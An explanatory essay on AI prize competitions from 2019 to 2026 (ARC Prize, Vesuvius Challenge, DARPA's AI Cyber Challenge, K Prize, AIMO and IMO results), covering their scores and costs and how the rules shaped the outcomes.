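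Another objection concerned cost. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) ask whether high scores from massive search are intelligence or a brute-force approximation of it. The cheaper o3 run scored 82.8 per cent on the 400 public evaluation puzzles and cost $6,677 at the original estimate, or about $17 a puzzle (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). An improved version of the ARChitects' system later scored 71.6 per cent on the same puzzles for about two cents each, but it could solve only grid puzzles, while o3-preview was a general model.

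Chollet has taken two positions on whether cost should count against a system like o3. His 2019 formula ignores computing power, but the prize's rules treated efficient use of it as part of intelligence. By that standard, an o3 run costing $4,560 a puzzle was far less efficient than a person.

Other critics questioned how much any ARC score could show. Mitchell doubted that solving the puzzles was "the golden ticket" to AGI and disliked adding "AGI" to the test's name. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Chollet had conceded in 2019 that he had not shown that ARC scores predict anything else. He and Knoop described beating the test as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, though they still expected a solution to be a discovery on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind modern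 language models. Later events fit the more modest view better. o3-preview was an early sign of a lasting improvement in reasoning models, but the puzzles soon stopped being useful for telling good models apart.

### After the threshold

By early 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had exceeded 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at about $7 a puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent at about $12, roughly 1/390 of the cost of the expensive o3 run a year earlier. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of that saving to generating fewer answers in parallel. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 98.5 per cent in June 2026, and by November models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached that score. *PotARCin* (2026) still uses the original puzzles, but to test whether a model that draws the right grid can also apply the rule in closely related tasks.

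Some of the rise may come from models having trained on the public puzzles, which have been online since 2019. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that many models did much worse on the semi-private puzzles. But the 98.5 per cent scores are on semi-private puzzles, so training on the public set cannot account for the whole rise.

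Quite small models can now reach the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.5 per cent in August 2026. At four bits each, its 27 billion parameters would take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which would fit on the graphics card used in the 2024 contest, though the model might not finish 100 puzzles in 12 hours. There has been little reason to try, since ARC Prize replaced the puzzles in 2025 and no longer offers the original grand prize.

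## Prizes for reading scrolls, fixing code and finding security flaws, 2023 to 2026

The ARC Prize's offline rule kept the strongest models out of its 2024 contest. Three other prizes had different rules on frontier models, test problems and sharing. The Vesuvius Challenge pays people to read ancient scrolls that are too fragile to open, and rewarded entrants for publishing their tools while the contest was still running. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge paid for software that finds and repairs security flaws, and gave every finalist credits for commercial models. The Konwinski Prize, or K Prize, offered $1 million for an open model that could repair real software faults, and tested entries only on faults reported after entries closed.

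| Goal | Task posed | Prize opened | First reached under any rules | First reached under the prize's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesuvius: read four passages inside a sealed scroll | early 2000s | March 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| AI Cyber Challenge: find and repair planted flaws | 2014, on simplified programs | August 2023 | no threshold | no threshold; final in August 2025 |
| K Prize: repair 90 per cent of newly reported faults | 2023 | December 2024 | unclear, because public tests use older faults | not in the first round, in 2025 |

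The AI Cyber Challenge was a fixed-deadline contest, so it has no solve date.

### Scrolls that nobody could open

The eruption of Mount Vesuvius in AD 79 carbonised a library of scrolls in a villa at Herculaneum. People found the scrolls in the eighteenth century and badly damaged many by trying to unroll them. Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, spent two decades developing "virtual unwrapping", which uses X-ray scans to flatten a scroll digitally. On 15 March 2023 he and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross launched the prize, with scans that anyone could download.

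The Vesuvius Challenge rules for the 2023 Grand Prize required four passages of at least 140 characters each, with no more than 15 per cent of the characters missing or illegible. Entries were due by 31 December. According to Vesuvius Challenge (2024), most of the organisers had put the chance of success below 30 per cent, since nobody had yet found a letter inside these scrolls.

A grand prize alone would have given entrants a reason to hide partial results. The organisers therefore paid smaller prizes about every two months, often of $1,000 to $10,000, and only to people who published their code or research. They also hired three people to trace the papyrus layers in the scans by hand and shared the results with everyone. That summer an entrant named Casey Handmer noticed a faint "crackle" in the shape of letters on these flattened layers. Luke Farritor, a student in Nebraska, trained a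 model on the crackle and found the first word, "purple".

On 12 October Farritor won $40,000 for reading more than ten letters in an area of four square centimetres, and Youssef Nader, a doctoral student in Berlin, won $10,000 for coming second, as Scientific American reported. Both men's code went online, and the Vesuvius Challenge organisers now called the Grand Prize "definitely achievable" in *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023).

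Farritor and Nader then joined Julian Schilliger, a robotics student in Zurich who had won three of the small prizes for tracing software. Their entry won $700,000 for 15 columns of Greek containing more than 2,000 characters. The text, about 5 per cent of the scroll, discusses pleasure. Entrants met the goal about nine and a half months after the launch, but several submitted in the last minutes before the deadline, so the date partly reflects when the deadline was set. The pace late in the year is more informative. Finding the first word took seven months, and reading 15 columns took only 80 more days.

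### How a model finds ink

The ink is hard to see in an X-ray because both it and the burnt papyrus are mostly carbon, so they look almost the same. The scan is a three-dimensional grid of tiny cubes, each with a brightness. A person or program first traces one layer of papyrus through the grid and flattens it, which leaves a thin slab of brightness values around the writing surface.

A neural network then examines the slab one small block at a time and estimates whether each spot has ink. The first training examples came from fragments that had broken off other scrolls. Infrared photographs show the ink on these fragments clearly, so researchers lined up each photograph with a scan of the same fragment to label the inked spots. Hundreds of teams built models this way in a $100,000 Kaggle contest. The models worked on fragments but not on the sealed scrolls until Nader adapted them.

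Next, people run the model on a sealed scroll, add the strokes that look most certain to the training examples, and train the model again so that it can detect fainter ink. They then repeat the process. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, still used this method on scrolls where ink was hard to see. If people accept a false stroke as a label, the model can learn to find more like it.

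The main 2023 model's small field of view guarded against invented text. It processed squares of 64 by 64 pixels, about half a millimetre across at that scan's resolution. A letter is several times larger, so the model could not complete a familiar letter or word. Letters appeared only when the program joined thousands of separate estimates. The organisers also reran the winners' code, and rival models produced the same text in the same places.

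A later scan, made up of cubes 2.4 micrometres wide instead of about 8, made the ink in that scroll directly visible and allowed a stronger check of the 2023 text. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026), the ink matched that text one-to-one.

### From 5 per cent to a whole scroll

Vesuvius Challenge's *2024 Prizes* (2024) offered $100,000 for the next goal, reading 90 per cent of each of four scrolls. The Vesuvius Challenge list of awards up to November 2026 shows no winner. The main obstacle had been ink detection in 2023, but by 2024 it was tracing the scrolls' layers. The 2023 text had cost more than $100 per square centimetre in manual labour, and crushed regions were even harder to trace.

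In June 2026 the Vesuvius team announced that it had read a whole scroll, PHerc. 1667. Earlier attempts to open it had left only the core, which is about 8 centimetres high. The original scroll was 19 to 24 centimetres high. Angelotti and colleagues recovered the lower parts of 22 columns, apparently from a Stoic work on ethics, and nine papyrologists checked the transcription. They also identified another scroll from its title as Book 8 of *On Gods* by the philosopher Philodemus. The night before the announcement, the team unwrapped about 140 columns of a third scroll, from which the 2023 winners had read 15.

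People still have to correct the traced surfaces. Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Problems* (2026) describes the process as semi-automated and says finer scans are only a partial remedy because going from 8 to 2 micrometres multiplies the data by 64. Understanding AI's *A volcano scorched hundreds of Roman scrolls* reported that decoding the roughly 300 intact scrolls could take several years with current techniques.

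The Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes* offers $800,000 to the first entrant to unroll one of 13 scrolls completely and make it legible by 25 June 2027, with at most eight hours of human input on the unrolling. In October and November 2026, entrants won $50,000 each for finding the first letters in five more scrolls.

### Security flaws, with commercial models supplied

DARPA, which had run the driving races, opened the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023 with ARPA-H, a government health research agency. Entrants built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, reports that the systems could use the internet only to reach commercial language models the organisers had approved and to get what they needed to build their software.

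Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest analysis of the contest in *SoK*. Several of them were on the winning team and others were organisers, so they had unusual access but also a stake in the result. In the August 2024 semi-final, 42 teams competed for seven places. Together, their systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15, and found one real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

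The final, in August 2025, ran for about 143 hours. Each of the seven teams could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits. The organisers planted 63 flaws in widely used programs. They based most of these on old flaws but wrote them by hand, so that a model could not have memorised the fixes.

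A team earned 1 or 2 points for proving that a flaw existed and 3 to 6 for a working repair, with the higher figure for an immediate answer and the lower for a last-minute one. Judging a warning from an automatic checker earned up to 1 point. Linking all the evidence about one flaw could add up to 7 points, or cost 7 if the link was wrong. The organisers also multiplied a team's score on each task by a factor for accuracy. The examples that Zhang and colleagues give fit the formula

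factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. With r = 0.9 the loss is negligible, with r = 0.5 it is 6 per cent, and with r = 0.4 it is 13 per cent. A team could thus afford some wrong guesses but not a flood of them.

| Team | Score | Spent on cloud computing | Spent on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
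| Theori | 210.7 | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,100 | $600 |

The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million (Trail of Bits, 2025). Theori came third but would have come second without the accuracy penalty for a burst of wrong submissions, which cost it $1.5 million.

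No team used up either allowance, and reliability mattered more than money. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large program filled their disks. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory early and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues later tested ordinary methods on the same 63 flaws. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, exposed 34. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code correctly repaired 33 when given proof of each flaw. A system that applied these methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

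According to DARPA, the finalists found 86 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 68 per cent, up from 37 and 25 at the semi-final. The final's percentages match 54 and 43 of 63 flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* had counted 70 flaws, which made the shares 77 and 61 per cent. With either count, the rise is not a clean measure of a year's progress in AI, because the finalists had larger budgets and the organisers had dropped a rule that gave a system credit for a repair only if it had also proved the flaw itself. Automatic tests can also accept bad repairs. Experts found that 20 of the 53 Claude Code repairs that passed them were wrong.

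DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. Total spending was $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes, far more than the 590 correct and incorrect submissions that Zhang and colleagues counted after removing duplicates. DARPA's average therefore probably counts many repeated successes. Dividing the total by the 43 repaired flaws gives about $8,300 each, though much of that paid for several teams to work on the same flaw. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

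### Faults reported after the deadline

SWE-bench, a test published in 2023, gives a program a description of a real fault in public software, and the program must change the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check the repair. Because the faults and their fixes are on the internet, a model may have seen the answers in training. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, wanted a version that made this impossible. Konwinski (2024) offered $1 million to the first open-source AI to score above 90 per cent on such a version.

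To solve this, Konwinski collected the test after entrants had submitted their programs. Only open models could win, a rule Semafor described as a way to encourage independent developers. The programs ran on Kaggle, offline and with limited computing power. The first round closed in March 2025 with 616 teams, according to *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025).

Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reported that the winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5 per cent of the problems and received $50,000. At the time, the best score was about 75 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness, and about 34 per cent on the full SWE-bench.

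Memorised answers are not the only possible explanation for the tenfold gap between 7.5 and 75 per cent. The full set and Verified were equally public, yet their top scores differed by a factor of two, so the choice of problems and the effort developers put into each test matter a great deal. The K Prize also excluded the best models. Konwinski acknowledged in TechCrunch's *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* (2025) that "scores would be different" if large companies had entered their biggest models. Separating the causes would require running a frontier model on the K Prize problems and the K Prize winner on SWE-bench Verified.

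The worry about memorised answers was nonetheless justified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the test increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A score above 90 per cent on Verified is therefore weak evidence that a model could meet Konwinski's threshold on new faults. The $1 million was still on offer when the first results came out, and Konwinski wrote after the first round closed that he was already working on the next phase.

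### How the rules shaped the results

| | Vesuvius Challenge, 2023 | AI Cyber Challenge | K Prize, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial frontier models | no part in the winning method | supplied to finalists | excluded |
| Test material | text that nobody had read | newly written flaws | faults reported after entries closed |
| Sharing | during the contest, to win small prizes | afterwards, to collect a prize | open models only |
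| Result | threshold reached in 9½ months | 68 per cent of flaws repaired after two years | 7.5 per cent, against a threshold of 90 |

Access to frontier models had the clearest effect on what people built. In the AI Cyber Challenge, about 94 per cent of spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and only one of the seven finalists used an open model it had trained further. Zhang and colleagues explain that such training was costly and uncertain, while prompting a commercial model was more predictable. The teams competed instead on the software around the models. AI made even that cheaper to produce, writing over 90 per cent of the code for Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams, which came fourth. K Prize entrants had to work with smaller models, as ARC Prize entrants had in 2024.

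New problems prevent memorisation, but each way of getting them has a drawback. Konwinski had to wait months for new faults to accumulate, so his result described programs that were already several months old. DARPA's organisers could write flaws on demand, though hand-made flaws may be easier or harder than natural ones. Nobody had read the scroll text before, so there was no answer key. Papyrologists spent January 2024 judging the entries, and direct confirmation from the better scan came only after the prize had been paid.

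The effect of sharing on speed is harder to isolate. All three Vesuvius winners had earlier won prizes that required them to publish, and Nader could build on both the crackle labels and the Kaggle models. The organisers believe that a single team working in secret would have been much less likely to succeed. But they had also paid for the tracing that led to the crackle's discovery, and nobody ran a similar contest without the publishing rule. In the AI Cyber Challenge, finalists could compete and collect prizes only if they agreed to release their systems, but the releases came too late for rivals to copy them during the final. Others can now use the systems, though each was built for a cloud cluster and a budget of hundreds of dollars per task, which few volunteer open-source maintainers have.

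## Prizes for olympiad mathematics, 2019 to 2026

The ARC Prize's 2024 contest and the K Prize both excluded frontier models, and it was unclear exactly how much this lowered the scores. Olympiad mathematics gives a better measure of that effect. The London trading firm XTX Markets has sponsored contests for open systems since 2024, and OpenAI ran one of its models on problems from the second contest at about the time it closed.

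| Goal | Task posed | Prize opened | First reached under any rules | First reached under the prize's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand prize: gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, by a publicly shared model | 2019 | November 2023 | July 2025 | apparently not yet, as of December 2026 |
| Third progress prize: 47 of 50 answers in five hours on one graphics card | November 2025 | November 2025 | unclear | not by the close in April 2026 |

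### A gold medal for a program

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, and must write full proofs. Each of the six problems is worth seven points. The gold-medal cutoff changes with the difficulty of the exam, and was 29 points out of 42 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

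In 2019, researchers including Daniel Selsam, Leonardo de Moura and Kevin Buzzard proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, to build a program that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They offered no money. The program would receive each problem in the formal language of Lean, software that checks proofs step by step, and return a proof in the same language. Lean had to be able to check the proof within ten minutes, and an incomplete proof would earn no points. The program would have the same time limit as the students and could use unlimited computing power, but its makers had to publish it before the Olympiad began.

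XTX Markets announced the $10 million Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize on 27 November 2023. Half of the fund is a grand prize for the first publicly shared model to reach gold-medal standard in a competition that the organisers approve, and the rest is for progress prizes. AIMO problems are in ordinary mathematical English, so entrants could start from a general language model and did not need to know Lean.

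### Why the contests ask for a number

Proofs need a marker who understands them, which is practical for six problems a year but not for thousands of teams that each want a daily score. The progress prizes run on Kaggle, so the organisers chose problems with whole-number answers, which a computer can mark instantly. Where the natural answer is a fraction, the setter rephrases the question. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a geometry problem in which the length of a line is m/n in lowest terms and the entrant must give m + n. Answers ranged from 0 to 999 in the first two contests and from 0 to 99,999 in the third, which reduced the chance of a correct blind guess to 1 in 100,000.

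The organisers also commissioned new problems to prevent memorisation. For the second contest, they promised 100 "AI hard" problems, meaning ones that brute-force calculation and guesswork would not solve, according to the announcement relayed by Rute (2024) in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*.

A correct numerical answer does not prove that the reasoning was sound. Štefánik and colleagues rewrite each problem's solution as a short program whose inputs are quantities in the question, such as the three sides of a triangle. Changing the inputs gives a new problem with a known answer. They report that such variants can systematically mislead strong models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro.

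### The three progress prizes

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the problems | school competitions | national olympiads | national olympiads to IMO |
| Hardware | one P100 or two T4 cards | four L4 cards | one H100 card |
| Time for 50 problems | nine hours | five hours | five hours |
| Best score | 29 | 34 | 46 on the public leaderboard, below 47 in the final |
| First prize | $131,072 | $262,144 | about $270,000 |

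Team Numina won the first contest against more than a thousand other teams, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. Numina started with a seven-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on mathematical text, and trained it further to mix written reasoning with short Python programs. Numina's system made 48 attempts at each problem, ran the programs, let the model correct its errors, and submitted the most common answer.

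The second contest's problems were so much harder that Numina's model solved only about two of 50. A model ten times its size solved about eight using Python. During the contest, Alibaba and DeepSeek released open-weight reasoning models, and entrants quickly built on them. A team from Nvidia trained its model on solutions to 540,000 problems and won with 34 correct answers. Nvidia's *Math Test?* reports that the team directed its prize to the company's charitable foundation.

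The third contest drew more than 4,000 teams. Many relied on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that just fits on an H100. By 1 December 2025, soon after the contest opened, the leader had solved 38 problems, according to a thread on a forum for Lean users (*Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*). By April the top public score was 46. The same thread lists an award of $1,589,248 for reaching 47.

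Nobody won that larger award. Nakago (2026), an entrant from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, says in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* that no team reached 47 and that the final ranking differed greatly from the public one. The organisers ran each entry twice and averaged the scores. Nakago's team scored 43 on the public problems and 41.5 on the private ones, according to a teammate, Yoshihara (2026), in *SOTAのさらに先へ*.

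In all three contests, the leading entrants started from models that companies had released for free, so the timing of improvements in capped systems depended partly on when those models were released.

### Voting over many attempts

Most entries used majority voting, in which the program attempts a problem several times, with some randomness, and submits the most common answer. This can work because, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision if each voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent. If each independent attempt has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of nine attempts is right about 73 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85 per cent.

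Attempts by one model are not fully independent, because the model may misread the problem in the same way each time. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the number of independent attempts that N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6, independent attempts. More attempts would add little, since Numina's 48 would be worth 3.2 and no number could be worth more than 3.4.

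Voting can also do worse than a single attempt. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, a vote over hundreds of attempts will almost always pick the wrong answer. Nakago calls contest mathematics "easy to guess, hard to verify", since a model often finds the right answer without being able to tell that it is right.

According to Nitarach, the contest's hosts found that gpt-oss-120b gave the right answer at least once on about 45.5 of the 50 private problems in 20 attempts at each, and on about 49 in 100 attempts. Nitarach's own entry, which used the same model with a vote among eight attempts, averaged only 39.3, though on the public problems. Yoshihara's team tested the model on 285 other problems. A single attempt was right 72.6 per cent of the time and a vote among eight 77.9 per cent, while at least one of 16 attempts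 was right on 92.3 per cent of the problems.

One way to close this gap is to have the model compare solutions instead of counting answers. Nvidia's 2025 winners proposed a version called GenSelect, in which the model reads several solutions together and picks the best. Yoshihara's team estimated that it could add eight points, but left it out of their entry because the results varied too much. They also rejected a method that merges several solutions into a new one, because it needed more text than the model could hold at once under the contest's limits.

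### A better model or a better prompt

Nitarach tested whether different instructions could make the attempts less alike. Some attempts followed the standard prompt, while others started with small cases, worked backwards, or identified the type of problem first. The whole run had to finish within five hours on one H100, which left about 340 seconds per problem. The model's weights filled 75 of the card's 80 gigabytes, leaving room for eight attempts at a time. To save time, the program moved on to the next problem as soon as four of the eight attempts gave the same answer.

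| Set-up | Public score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, standard prompt, eight attempts | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Three mixtures of prompts | 38, 40 and 40 |
| A single alternative prompt for all eight attempts | 36 to 39 |
| A prompt to write code first | 41, then 38 and 34 when repeated |
| Smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, eight attempts | 31.0 (average of three runs) |
| Smaller model, 32 attempts | 26 |

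Switching models moved the score by about eight points. Nitarach estimates that changing prompts moved it by about two, although one alternative prompt lowered it by 3.3. Most of the prompt results came from single runs, and scores from identical runs of the standard set-up had a standard deviation of 1.7, so the small gains may have been due to chance. The smaller model did worse with 32 attempts than with eight because each attempt had less time.

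Nitarach's explanation for these results is weaker than the results themselves. The paper argues that randomness had already made the attempts as different as they could be, because the estimated correlation was negative in all 19 cases where it was possible to calculate it. The estimate for a problem with v correct answers in N attempts is

ρ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)], with p = v/N

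Substituting v = Np reduces this to −1/(N − 1), whatever the votes were, which gives the paper's values of −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three. The formula therefore cannot show whether the attempts were correlated. The scores are better evidence that the prompts made little difference.

Combining different models may work better than combining prompts. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Nvidia entered at the Olympiad itself. In the paper's tests, a second version of the model with different training solved problems that the first could not, while doubling the first version's attempts added little. But two large models would not fit together on one H100.

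Further training also brought small gains under the cap. Yoshihara's team trained gpt-oss-120b on about ten billion tokens of solutions to hard problems, and its vote-of-eight accuracy rose from 77.9 to 78.6 per cent. It was more useful to have a small model draft text for the large one, as Frieder did for ARC-AGI-2. This cut the running time on 50 practice problems from 342 minutes to 253, which brought it within the five-hour limit.

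Luck mattered considerably at the top of the ranking. Nitarach estimated that an unchanged notebook had a 5.6 per cent chance of scoring at least 42 on any run. Nitarach made 42 submissions, which gives about a 91 per cent chance of reaching that score at least once. Nakago argues that entries with a lower average but more variable scores beat steadier ones, because only the best few of several thousand win money. The notebook received the problems one at a time in random order, so a program that spent too long on early ones might run out of time. Nakago suggests showing all the problems at the start. The best score on such a leaderboard is therefore higher than the same system would usually get, and a forecaster should discount it.

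### How far the capped entries trailed

In September 2025 the AIMO organisers published a test of o3-preview, the OpenAI model that had passed the ARC Prize's threshold, on 50 problems from the second contest. It scored 43, 46 and 47 at three increasing levels of computing. Nitarach dates the test to March 2025 and adds that commercial models could solve all 50 with enough computing. The best Kaggle entry, whose computing was capped, scored 34, nine points below o3-preview's lowest score and 13 below its highest.

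Expressing that gap in months requires the date on which a capped entry could have scored 43 on the same problems. Capped systems had almost certainly caught up by April 2026, 13 months after the test, because the top public score in the third contest had reached 46 by then on harder problems. The earliest plausible date is August 2025, five months after the test, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. Counted from December 2024, when OpenAI first announced o3-preview's results, the lag is 8 to 16 months, and about a year is a reasonable central estimate.

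The organisers also replaced four L4 cards with a much faster H100 between the two contests. Some of the catching up therefore came from extra computing power, and the lag would probably have been longer on the old hardware.

### The Olympiad without a cap

Meanwhile, companies with no limit on computing had been working towards the Olympiad itself.

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Who marked it |
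|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 (silver) | the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 (gold) | IMO graders |
| 2025 | an experimental OpenAI model | 35 (gold) | three former IMO medallists |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 and Huawei's Celia | 42 each | IMO graders, by RedNote's account |
| 2026 | Nvidia's open system | 30 (gold) | IMO graders |

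According to Google DeepMind (2025), experts had to translate the 2024 problems into formal language for its system, which took up to three days to solve them. It missed gold by one point. A year later Gemini Deep Think worked directly from the English text and wrote its proofs in English within the students' time limit. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed its gold-medal score. OpenAI, which also claimed gold, arranged its own marking, according to posts in Jiang's thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025). Winning gold did not require the formal proofs that the IMO Grand Challenge had specified, and it happened sooner than many forecasters had expected.

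Both 2025 systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which put them exactly on the gold-medal cutoff and at about the 92nd percentile of contestants (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). The research group Epoch AI considered this only a modest advance (*We didn't learn much from the IMO*). The first five problems were easy to medium by Olympiad standards, and earlier systems had already solved similar ones, so the improvement was mainly in reliability. The sixth was one of only three problems since 2000 with the highest difficulty rating, so failing it was little evidence of the systems' limits.

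The 2026 results are harder to explain by reliability alone. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0 solved all six problems. Only seven of the 666 students in Shanghai got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to reply within a time limit, and could not help their systems. The Standard adds that Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, tried the problems on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored the full 42 points. Das ran this test privately, and his firm has invested in Anthropic.

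Winning a gold medal with open models could still take a lot of computing. Nvidia's system began each problem with 384 attempts, from three versions of one model and eight prompts. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the models revised the best ones using the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds. Accepted proofs went through 48 more judgments, and the system submitted the one with the highest average score.

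Nvidia's system used about 4,800 GPU-hours in total on six problems, or 800 each. The third AIMO contest allowed five GPU-hours for 50 problems, or 0.1 each. Nvidia's system therefore used about 8,000 times as many GPU-hours per problem, and on newer chips. However, it had to write proofs, while the contest entries only had to give a number.

Nvidia's automatic judges put the total at about 32 points, while the IMO's graders gave 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, on which the graders awarded one point each. A separate panel of models, which graded the proofs after the event, made the same mistake. Moshkov and colleagues concluded that the models shared a blind spot, which is a good reason to keep human experts in any contest that asks for proofs.

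A vendor's test suggests that IMO gold may now take less computing. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 30 on the 2026 problems in blind marking, for 12 cents in total. Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much. DeepSeek's score was only one point above the gold cutoff, so another run could easily have fallen short.

Open models have followed closely behind private ones at the Olympiad. In November 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that reached gold level on that summer's problems, four months after Google and OpenAI did. Within a year, an open system had received an official gold-level score from the IMO. These gaps are shorter than or about equal to the estimated lag in the capped contests, which suggests that publishing a model's weights delays developers less than fitting the model onto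 one graphics card.

The $5 million AIMO grand prize appears to be unclaimed as of December 2026. The two systems that won gold in 2025 were private. Nvidia's 2026 system reached the gold standard under official marking, and Nvidia has published its models, training data and code. But the prize's terms also require entry in an AIMO-approved competition. RedNote has said it will release dots-note-3.0 too.

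### A contest for fully open models

In June 2026 the AIMO Prize announced a contest open only to models from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families (AIMO Prize, 2026). Their makers, the Allen Institute for AI, Hugging Face and a group of Swiss public institutions, publish the training data and methods as well as the weights. The contest has six problems in the style of the IMO, and experts mark the proofs.

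The rule on models is much stricter than in the earlier contests. Researchers can search OLMo's training text for a problem or one like it, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what gpt-oss-120b was trained on, even though anyone can download it. Entrants can also no longer wait for a large company to release a stronger model. Such releases raised scores considerably in 2025 and 2026. The best open-weight models are well ahead of the fully open ones, so gold-level proofs are likely to arrive later under this rule than they did for Nvidia. With only six problems, the experts can read every proof, so guessing the right number no longer earns credit.

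## The ARC Prize on harder puzzles and games, 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI's o3-preview passed the ARC Prize's threshold in December 2024, the organisers were already preparing a harder test. In March 2025 they released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the coloured grids but made the rules behind them more complicated. A year later they added ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions. The best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026. Frontier models' scores on the games rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent between March and September 2026, though the top September score depended heavily on the software that ran the model.

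| Goal | Task posed | Prize opened | First reached under any rules | First reached under the prize's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve 85 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles | March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | between February and June 2026 | by 2 November 2026 |
| Score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games | March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | November 2026 | not yet, as of December 2026 |

### Harder puzzles in the same format

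In 2020, teams using brute-force search had between them solved nearly half of the first test's private puzzles. The organisers wanted puzzles that such programs could not solve, and ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-2 as having the same format but being "resistant to brute force". Many of its puzzles combine several rules, or make a rule depend on something elsewhere in the grid. For example, a puzzle might require the solver to colour each shape according to a key in the corner, then move only the shapes with a hole. A person soon notices the key and the holes, but each extra step gives a search program many times more combinations to try.

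The organisers also tested the puzzles on people and found that those without training could solve all of them, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. They calibrated the sets by difficulty, with 120 puzzles each in the public and semi-private evaluation sets, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). A score on one hidden set therefore predicts the score on another better than it did for the first test. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved only about 3 per cent of the new semi-private puzzles.

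### 2025: practice puzzles written by a model

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. NVARC, a team of two Nvidia researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, won first place with a score of 24.03 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* gives the cost as $0.20 a puzzle. That figure follows from the contest's limits, which gave each notebook an allowance worth about $50 to work through both hidden sets, 240 puzzles in all.

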